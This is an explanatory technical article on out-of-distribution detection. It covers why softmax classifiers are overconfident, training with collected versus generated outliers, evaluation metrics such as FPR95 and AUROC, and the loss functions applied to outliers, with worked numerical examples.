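# Synthetic outliers in training for out-of-distribution detection and representation learning

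## Why a classifier needs examples from outside its classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source and classes as the model's training data. One approach adds synthetic outliers to the training data. These are images, texts or vectors that an algorithm generates to represent inputs from outside the classes. Training pushes the network to produce a different output for these examples, in the hope that its output will also differ for real unfamiliar inputs. Generated examples are also used in contrastive learning, which trains networks to place related examples close together and unrelated ones far apart. The aim there is to learn better features, and detection is at most a by-product.

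Classifiers usually rely on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It often fails outside the laboratory. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that finds and labels objects in road scenes, trained on BDD-100k, a driving dataset that covers things like cars and stop signs. When a moose appears in the picture, the model assigns it to one of the known classes with high confidence.

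### From pixels to a misleading probability

The model first draws a box around the moose and passes the contents through many layers. The last layer but one outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred, known as the feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. A final linear layer multiplies the features by one set of weights per class and adds up the products. The result is one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

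p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Suppose that there are three classes (car, pedestrian, stop sign) and that the moose produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so "car" gets 97.6%. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". And only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 also give "car" 97.6%, although every one of them is five points lower. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have separated a real car from something that only faintly resembles one. (Another score, energy, keeps that level.)

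In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class had an average probability of 91%. They attribute such high probabilities partly to the exponential in the softmax, because a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot.

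Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. That average includes only in-distribution (ID) examples, meaning those from the training source and classes. Two networks that give the same probabilities for all the cars and stop signs therefore have the same loss, even if one gives the moose 98% and the other 35%. Du, Wang and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions, with three clusters of points and a three-way softmax classifier. The classifier separates the clusters well, but it is also very confident in regions far from all of them.

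Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large family of networks becomes overconfident on inputs scaled up far enough. These networks are built from linear operations and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, αx eventually stays inside a single region. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider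 very weak. Dividing the logits by a fixed constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence.

However, the theorem requires an unbounded input space, and pixel values are bounded. It therefore does not apply directly to photographs or prove that a moose must get a confident label. The behaviour is also not common to all classifiers. The same work proves that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from stored points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data.

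### Scores and thresholds

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For image classification, they use class labels to decide what is OOD. A picture of an apple is OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, because "apple" is not one of the ten. Open-set recognition is nearly the same problem. It holds back some classes of a dataset and uses them as the unknowns at test time.

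Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too varied to separate near from far by content, so Zhang and colleagues group the test sets for that benchmark by how difficult detection is, which makes near-OOD harder partly by definition.

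An OOD detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. It accepts the input as ID if the score is below the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some authors flip the sign, so that high scores mean ID. A post-hoc method computes the score from a trained network without retraining it.

The first is maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Its OOD score is the negative of the largest class probability. A detector only needs to rank outliers above in-distribution inputs, so it can still detect the noise that got 91% if real digits mostly get 99%.

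The second approach measures distance in feature space instead of using the class probabilities. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, run every training image through the network, scale each feature vector to length one and store it. They compute a new input's scaled feature vector in the same way. The score is its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They choose the threshold so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, passes. This step needs no OOD examples.

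Both methods use the trained network without changing it. If the network maps the moose to a feature vector among those of the horses or the cars, the distance to its nearest neighbours is small, and the score cannot distinguish it from the known classes.

### FPR95 and AUROC on ten scores

Suppose that a detector assigns these scores to five ID and five OOD inputs, where higher means more likely OOD:

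- ID: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60
- OOD: 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With five ID inputs, accepting four would be only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which requires a threshold just above 0.60. At that threshold it also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.50, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

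AUROC uses no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The five OOD and five ID inputs here form 25 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.30 and 0.50 each score higher than four of the ID inputs, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%.

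The first of these measures, FPR95, is easy to misread. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which popularized training on collected outliers, counts OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, the threshold must drop to 0.30 to catch all five OOD inputs. One of the five ID inputs, at 0.60, then raises a false alarm, so FPR95 is 20%.

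The two versions can also move independently. If the OOD input at 0.30 had scored 0.01 instead, the results would change as follows.

| Measure | Original scores | One OOD score moved to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD accepted when 95% of ID passes | 40% | 40% |
| ID flagged when 95% of OOD is caught | 20% | 100% |
| AUROC | 92% | 76% |

A single OOD input that looks completely normal ruins the 2018 measure but doesn't affect the other. AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the classes and negating the scores doesn't change any pairwise comparison.

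The 2018 FPR95 figures therefore cannot be compared directly with those from later work that counts ID as positive, such as Sun and colleagues or Du's *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% and Sun and colleagues 57.67%. The networks and test sets also differ, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the definition. A paper's date doesn't reliably indicate which definition it uses, since Zhang and colleagues still treated OOD as positive in 2023. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID, unless noted otherwise.

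Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data raises about 50 false alarms for every OOD input.

By these measures, the baseline performs better than its raw probabilities would suggest. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes, its average confidence on them was 72%, yet the baseline still reached an AUROC of 95%. The baseline did much worse when the outside examples were close to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on words from weblogs, the AUROC was only 61%.

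Sun and colleagues found that, on the same CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 was 57.67% with maximum softmax probability and 29.15% with nearest-neighbour distance. Training a network with a contrastive loss, which packs each class more tightly in feature space, reduced FPR95 further to 11.07% with the same kind of nearest-neighbour score.

### Adding outliers to the training

If training shapes what a score can detect, it makes sense to train for detection directly. In its general form the idea is to minimise a sum:

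average ID loss + λ × average outlier loss

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the network for treating outliers as members of a class, for instance by training it to give them equal probabilities over all classes. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, with hardly any change in classification accuracy. Du describes the same sum as an accuracy risk plus a weighted reliability risk. Salehi and colleagues find that the idea also arose separately in neighbouring fields, as background modelling and semi-supervised anomaly detection.

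Hein and colleagues introduced an early version with generated outliers. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images, made by either shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. The network was trained to output equal probabilities for all classes on these images. It still gave confident predictions on inputs very close to them, so they added a step that searches a small neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trains on that variant.

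No set of outliers can cover everything that is not a car or a stop sign, so the method is useful only if it also lowers the network's confidence on inputs unlike the outliers. The training loss alone does not show whether this has happened, because two different networks can reach the same low loss. One learns a tight boundary around the known classes and gives low confidence to anything outside it, such as a moose. The other learns a feature found only in the outliers, such as the texture of the noise, and remains as confident as before on everything else.

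Evidence is mixed on whether training with outliers helps a classifier detect other kinds of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis, but Zhang and colleagues saw benefits mainly when the test inputs resembled the training outliers. Much of the later work on synthetic outliers aims for broader detection by placing the outliers well, usually close to the known classes.

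*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates outliers as feature vectors in the gaps between classes, then applies the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 46.68%, against 56.96% for the same score on the network before this extra training. But the method also uses a contrastive loss, and a comparison model with a contrastive loss and no outliers reached 49.64%, so the outliers account for perhaps three of the ten percentage points of improvement.

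Outlier training and data augmentation both add altered examples, but they differ in how the network should classify them. Augmentation keeps each example's label, so the network should still confidently classify a mirrored car as a car, whereas it should have low confidence on an outlier, which belongs to none of the known classes. Augmentation can still improve detection. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 77.49%. They suggest that more varied examples of a class make the network rely less on accidental cues, which OOD images may share.

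Robustness to blur, noise or a change of style is a separate goal. A good system should recognise a blurry dog rather than reject it. Existing detectors handle this badly. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID test data, the same baseline fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The need to recognise such images also limits how outliers can be generated. A dog photograph with its pixels shuffled no longer shows a dog and can serve as an outlier, but a mildly blurred one still does, and training on it labelled as an outlier would teach the network to reject inputs it should classify.

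## Collected outliers compared with generated ones

The simplest way to get outliers is to download them. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, a model trains on its normal data and a large public dataset of other things. They write that researchers had previously assumed outliers must be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the training data. They claimed that real examples are enough if they are varied.

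### How outlier exposure works

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted loss on outliers. The outlier loss depends on the kind of model. For a classifier, it is lowest when the model gives an outlier equal probability for every class, but for other models it can compare an outlier with an ID example.

PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a penalty that applied whenever an outlier's log-probability was not lower than an ID image's by a set margin, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

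Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers for classifiers of small images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32-pixel images from the web. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text they used WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles split into sentences. They removed every tiny image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, and every ImageNet-22K image that belongs to ImageNet-1K, to keep the training outliers separate from the test data.

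They first trained each image classifier in the usual way, then fine-tuned a copy for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with outliers added. They fine-tuned text classifiers for only two epochs. Because the fine-tuning was so short, many of the experiments used only about 1% of the 80 million images. Training with outliers from the start sometimes worked even better. They chose the settings using separate validation outliers and did not adjust them to any test set.

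The table shows results for maximum softmax probability before and after fine-tuning, averaged over many kinds of OOD input. FPR95 has its 2018 definition here, the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

| Training data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
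| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

For text, the false positive rate with 90% of OOD inputs caught (FPR90) fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one of movie reviews.

### What makes a collected set useful

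The variety of an outlier set seems to matter more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. Their test data had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more barely helped.

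This test doesn't fully separate variety from size, because more classes normally also means more images. Two other results are better evidence. Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. But 50,000 examples from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger sample.

The outliers also shouldn't be too easy to recognise. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by preprocessing the outlier sentences to look more like the training data. Without this step, the network could rely on a superficial difference between the two sources. However, when they gave difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

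Images have the same problem with superficial cues. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that collected outliers usually come from a different dataset than the ID images. The two datasets can also differ in image quality or cropping, and the network may learn those differences instead of differences in content. It could then miss an unknown object photographed in the same style as the ID images. Some methods avoid this by clustering a pool of unlabelled images to pick out those that belong to the known classes.

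### Comparisons with generated outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried two kinds of synthetic outlier. The first was images distorted with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting any other outliers. The second was images from a generative adversarial network (GAN). An earlier method trains the GAN together with the classifier to produce images near the boundary between classes. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier trained with the GAN on real outliers.

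| Training data and measure | Baseline | With GAN images | With GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 (2018 meaning) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 (2018 meaning) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN images made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 they made FPR95 worse. Adding real outliers helped a lot, but the last column combines both sources, so it shows how much real outliers add to GAN images, not how the two compare on their own. The GAN was also at a disadvantage compared with its original publication, where its inventors tuned a separate network for each test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all test sets, which is more realistic because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. But the result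 is mainly evidence against the GANs of 2018, which could not produce larger images or text reliably enough for the comparison.

Later methods did much better. VOS, which generates feature vectors instead of images, came close to real outliers in object detection. Du and colleagues trained two detectors with the same architecture on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 20 object classes such as people, cars and sheep. One used VOS, and the other used outlier exposure with images from OpenImages, a large public photo collection from which they had carefully removed overlaps with PASCAL VOC. On images from a third dataset, MS-COCO, the AUROC was 88.70% for VOS and 90.18% for the real outliers.

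The gap of about 1.5 points is only slightly larger than VOS's standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs. The two detectors also used different losses, which could easily matter more than the outliers. When Du and colleagues kept the VOS outliers but treated them as an extra class, the AUROC fell from 88.70% to 85.26%. The comparison therefore shows that VOS as a whole is competitive, but not whether its outliers are better or worse than real ones.

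In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared generated images with real ones as training outliers. Their method, Dream-OOD, uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate images that deviate from the training classes. They trained one CIFAR-100 classifier with 100,000 of these images and another, under the same training configuration, with 300,000 real images. The classifier trained with generated images had a better FPR95, here the share of OOD inputs accepted, at 40.31% against 54.32%, but a slightly worse AUROC, at 90.15% against 91.34%.

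Both results can be true. The classifier trained on generated images lets through fewer OOD inputs at the threshold used for FPR95, but it must let through more at some other thresholds, since its AUROC is lower. The better set of outliers therefore depends on how many false alarms a user can tolerate.

Dream-OOD's results also vary widely across the five test sets. FPR95 was 1.10% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, and 70.85% on Places365. Without iSUN, the average would be about 50% instead of 40%. Du, Sun and colleagues report only averages for the real images, so it's unclear whether the advantage in FPR95 is general or comes mostly from one test set.

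A third comparison, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), used the same loss for every set of outliers. It trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with three outlier sets: house numbers, CIFAR-10 images, and generated images that closely resemble CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which was not among the outlier sets, the networks trained with generated images did best and those trained with house numbers did worst. But the two real sets were weak baselines, because neither is varied and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that CIFAR-10 is almost useless as an outlier set for CIFAR-100.

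A clean test would change only the source of the outliers and keep the network, loss, number of outliers and test sets the same. Such tests are hard to find. The main results for VOS leave out methods that use collected outliers, and so do those in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), which samples outlier features differently. Both papers give fairness as the reason, since the other methods use only ID data. That is reasonable for ranking methods with equal access to data, but it doesn't help someone who could download a set of outliers.

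Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the question either. *RODEO* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate outliers that are varied and close to the normal data, and reports large gains over existing detectors, including two that use Tiny ImageNet as outliers. But it focuses on adversarial attacks, where someone makes small changes to an image to fool the detector, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary inputs.

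*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), however, still describes methods with collected outliers as the most effective approach. Its method changes the target probabilities for the outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, it lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 9.11% for far-OOD inputs and by 0.64% for near-OOD inputs. If changing the targets alone can make such a difference, a comparison that changes both the loss and the outliers provides little evidence about the effect of the outliers.

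The researchers who ran these experiments also had a stake in the results. The inventors of outlier exposure reported the result most favourable to real outliers, and people who had just proposed ways to generate outliers reported the results favourable to generated ones. Real outliers clearly beat the early GAN images, but neither source has a consistent advantage when the generated outliers come from newer methods.

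### When real outliers are available

The choice between collected and generated outliers often depends on whether a suitable dataset exists. For everyday photographs it usually does, and a small one may be enough. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, studied anomaly detection, in which a model distinguishes normal inputs from abnormal ones without sorting the normal ones into classes. In their main test, one class counts as normal and all the others as anomalies. They trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish the normal images from random photographs. On ImageNet, 256 random photographs were enough to outperform the best previous methods, which often used tens of thousands. A single well-chosen photograph gave an AUROC of 79.3%.

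This test is unusually favourable to random photographs because the anomalies are themselves photographs of everyday things. The normal class is also narrow. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into the normal set and left out only one as the anomaly, the methods needed more outliers to perform best. That setup is closer to OOD detection, where the classifier usually knows many classes, so the figure of 256 probably doesn't apply directly there.

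With fewer than 32 outliers, or uninformative ones, an ordinary classifier did worse than a model that maps normal data close to a central point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. The classifier only has to separate the normal data from the few outliers it is given, so new anomalies can easily fall on the normal side of its boundary. The other model encloses the normal data in a compact region, which depends less on which outliers are available.

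Random photographs were also not very informative for textures or for MVTec-AD, a set of factory photographs whose anomalies include defective screws. Training on a picture of a beach does little to help a network distinguish a good screw from a scratched one. Several of the best methods for MVTec-AD generate artificial anomalies instead.

Outliers can also be harder to collect when a model knows more classes, because fewer images in a general collection are certain to lie outside all of them. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark provides outlier training sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, but none for ImageNet-1K. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD inputs. For instance, a classifier of bird species would need birds of other species as outliers, and random web images contain few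 of them.

Training on collected outliers can also make a classifier less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained normally and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But when the known classes appeared in an altered form, the classifier trained with outliers was over 10% less accurate than the other. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen almost no loss of accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary test images. Generated outliers could have the same effect, since they also teach the network to be uncertain about anything unusual.

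### Cleaning, licences and missing datasets

A collected outlier set needs cleaning before use to remove images of known classes. If "truck" is a known class and the set contains pictures of trucks, the ordinary loss raises the probability of "truck" for some trucks while the outlier loss lowers it for others. Removing duplicate images isn't enough, because other photographs of trucks would remain. Du, Sun and colleagues count the labour of gathering and cleaning among the main drawbacks of collected data.

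Such overlaps are common. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the test sets for their CIFAR-10 benchmark.

Training outliers can also overlap with the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. In the first version of the same benchmark, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the OOD test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the task then becomes ordinary classification, because the network has already trained on examples of the classes it is supposed to detect as OOD.

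Generated outliers still need cleaning. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses a generative model to paint unusual objects into photographs of streets. The painting can also alter cars or pedestrians in the same picture, so the original regions have to be restored to keep modified ID objects out of the outliers. The generator also draws on a list of 90 object types, 20 of which occur in the test sets, so overlap with the test data remains possible. With the total number of training images fixed at 10,702, only a quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement in OOD detection and left accuracy on the known objects essentially unchanged.

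Public datasets can also disappear. The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset used in the original experiments is no longer available, so *DOS* (2023) used a surviving subset of 300,000 images. The real images in the Dream-OOD comparison came from the same subset. Anyone using collected outliers in a product has to check that the licences allow it, which is difficult for millions of pictures from different websites.

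Wan and colleagues describe several methods that combine collection and generation by modifying real outliers. MixOE blends them with ID images, and DOE transforms them into examples that are harder for the current model. These methods keep some of the variety of real data while moving the outliers closer to the known classes, but they still need a collected set.

### Outside data in the generator

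Dream-OOD saves its users the work of collecting outliers, but it depends on far more outside data than ordinary outlier exposure does. Although Du, Sun and colleagues describe it as "provided with only the in-distribution (ID) data and classes", it generates images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. That is more than 16,000 times as many images as the real outlier set in their comparison. The same tradeoff applies to more recent methods such as *GOOD* (2025), which generates 23,000 outlier images with a later version of Stable Diffusion.

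This makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. The generator was probably trained on images of many of the objects in the OOD test sets, so training on its pictures may give the classifier some information about those objects. Liznerski and colleagues raise a similar concern about CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, which detects anomalies well without further training. They cite an experiment in which CLIP's developers removed the overlap between its training data and various test sets, and average performance hardly changed. That result is reassuring for CLIP, but it doesn't directly address generated outliers.

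Dependence on web images also limits where these methods work. *BOOD* (2025), another diffusion-based method, acknowledges that its performance may suffer when the ID data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data. Medical scans or factory parts could be such cases, and suitable real outliers are often hard to find for these too. VOS doesn't need an image generator because it computes its outliers from the features of the training examples.

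## The loss applied to outliers

An outlier influences a network only through the loss applied to it. That loss can train the network to give outliers equal class probabilities, a higher energy, an extra class or a greater distance from the known classes. The choice of loss also matters at test time, because the detection score may not measure the property that the loss changed.

In the formulas below, f₁ to f_K are the logits for the K known classes and p₁ to p_K are the softmax probabilities.

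### Equal class probabilities

For classifiers, outlier exposure uses the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities:

L_uniform = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K

With a uniform target over K classes, the cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum, log K, when the model gives every class a probability of 1/K. With three classes, the minimum is about 1.10. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target when classes are unbalanced, although the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

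Like softmax, this loss depends only on the differences between logits. It can make the predicted class probabilities for an outlier more uniform without changing the overall level of the logits.

### High energy

Energy measures that level:

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as an OOD score, where higher energy means more likely OOD. When one logit is much larger than the others, energy is roughly minus that logit. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a top probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies are easier to tell apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Replacing maximum softmax probability with energy lowered average FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 network from 51.04% to 33.01% without retraining. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on textures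 and house numbers.

Four sets of logits for three classes show how energy and the uniform loss can disagree. The last set is the faint "car" from the softmax example in the first section.

| Logits | Largest probability | Uniform loss | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 98.7% | 3.35 | −5.01 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 33.3% | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 33.3% | 1.10 | −6.10 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 97.6% | 3.02 | −1.02 |

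Suppose the logits (5, 0, 0) come from a real car and (5, 5, 5) from an outlier. The outlier matches the uniform target exactly, so the uniform loss has zero gradient with respect to its logits. But its energy is lower than the car's, so an energy detector would rate it as more ordinary than the car. With logits of (1, −3, −4), the energy is high enough to look like an outlier's, but a detector based on maximum softmax probability would accept the input as a car.

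Training for high energy therefore needs a different loss. Liu and colleagues use a squared hinge with two margins, averaged over ID examples x_in and outliers x_out:

L_hinge = max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first term penalises ID examples whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −2, the loss is zero for the car at −5.01 and for an outlier with logits (0, 0, 0). An outlier with logits (5, 5, 5) has an energy of −6.10, so its loss is (−2 + 6.10)², or about 16.8.

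For the loss to create a gap, m_in has to be lower than m_out. The paper lists candidate values of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, which look swapped. As printed, they would let ID examples and outliers have the same energy with zero loss.

VOS avoids the margins with a logistic loss. Du and colleagues feed the energy into a small two-layer network φ, which learns during training how to turn energy into a logit for "outlier". With v for a synthetic outlier, their equation 5 simplifies to:

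L_logistic = log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) + log(1 + exp(φ(E(x_in))))

The loss is small when φ is strongly positive for outliers and strongly negative for ID examples. If φ(E) were E + 3, the loss would be 0.13 for the car, 0.14 for an outlier at (0, 0, 0) and 3.14 for one at (5, 5, 5). Unlike the hinge loss, this loss never reaches zero, so even examples that are already classified correctly produce a small gradient.

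Just above this equation, the paper prints a 0/1 loss that the logistic loss is meant to approximate. According to the text, energy should be negative on ID data and positive on outliers, but the formula's inequality signs are reversed, so it penalizes exactly those cases. Equation 5 has the right direction.

In object detection, Du and colleagues also multiply each exponential in the energy by a learned weight for its class, because some classes have many more training objects than others. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) uses the same weighted energy and a similar logistic loss, but its outliers come from a different generator, so the loss doesn't depend on how VOS samples outliers.

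### An extra class or a separate output

A classifier can also have a (K+1)-th class for outliers. ID examples keep their labels, and the loss on an outlier is:

L_extra = −log p_(K+1)

This is closer to the logistic loss than it looks. If E is still the energy over the K known classes, the extra class has the probability

p_(K+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f_(K+1) + E)))

The outlier loss is then log(1 + exp(−(f_(K+1) + E))), which is the logistic loss with f_(K+1) + E in place of φ(E). For an ID example, the cross-entropy over K+1 classes is the sum of the ordinary cross-entropy over K classes and the ID term of this same logistic loss. The main differences from the loss with φ are that the extra logit can use any information in the features, whereas φ receives only the energy, and that the ID term in the K+1-class loss always has a weight of one.

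Another option is to keep the K-way classifier and add a separate yes-or-no output to the same network. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) train such an output with a logistic loss to distinguish ID examples from outliers. This output can also learn from ID examples without class labels. The approach beat outlier exposure when only 10% of the ID training data had labels.

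Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar with an existing detector that has a separate output, b(x), for the network's confidence. They added 0.5 × log b(x) to the loss for outliers, which lowers the confidence on them. FPR95, as the term was used in 2018, fell from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Distance from the classes and margins between scores

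The loss can also act on an outlier's position in feature space. A class prototype is a point that represents a class, often the average feature vector of its training examples. An outlier should lie far from every prototype, so the loss uses its distance to the nearest one.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, test a loss of this kind. Their distance from a feature vector z to class k is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the class varies little:

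d_k(z) = sum over i of ((z − μ_k) · v_i)² / (s_i + ε)

Here μ_k is the class average, the v_i are the main directions of variation, s_i is the variance along each direction and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For an ID example of class y and an outlier, the loss is:

L_margin = max(0, d_y(z_in) − min_k d_k(z_out) + m)

Suppose the ID example is a distance of 2 from its own class, the outlier is 9, 4 and 7 from the three classes, and the margin m is 3. The loss uses only the outlier's distance to the nearest class, so it is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. Moving the outlier further from the other two classes would not change the loss.

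The same margin works with any OOD score. In their main version, Karzanov and Detyniecki replace the distances with energy, which gives max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m). Their printed energy term appears to lack its minus sign, and training would go in the wrong direction without it. They recompute the margin for each batch as the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of the ID scores, so it doesn't have to be chosen by hand.

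Margins between scores are also useful for models without classes. For the image density model PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues set the margin between the log-probabilities of an ID image and an outlier to one unit per pixel.

A loss with a single margin controls the gap between two scores but not their level, so energies of −5 and −2 give the same loss as −105 and −102. Liu and colleagues tried this loss and found that the gap could stabilize while the energies kept changing. Training was more stable with two separate margins.

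### Matching the test score to the loss

The natural score at test time is the quantity that the loss controls. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024), for example, pairs the uniform loss with maximum softmax probability and the extra-class loss with the probability of the extra class. After training with a hinge on energy, the matching score is energy. VOS uses the output of its logistic branch. This output ranks inputs in the same order as energy alone if φ always increases with energy, but the loss does not guarantee that φ does so.

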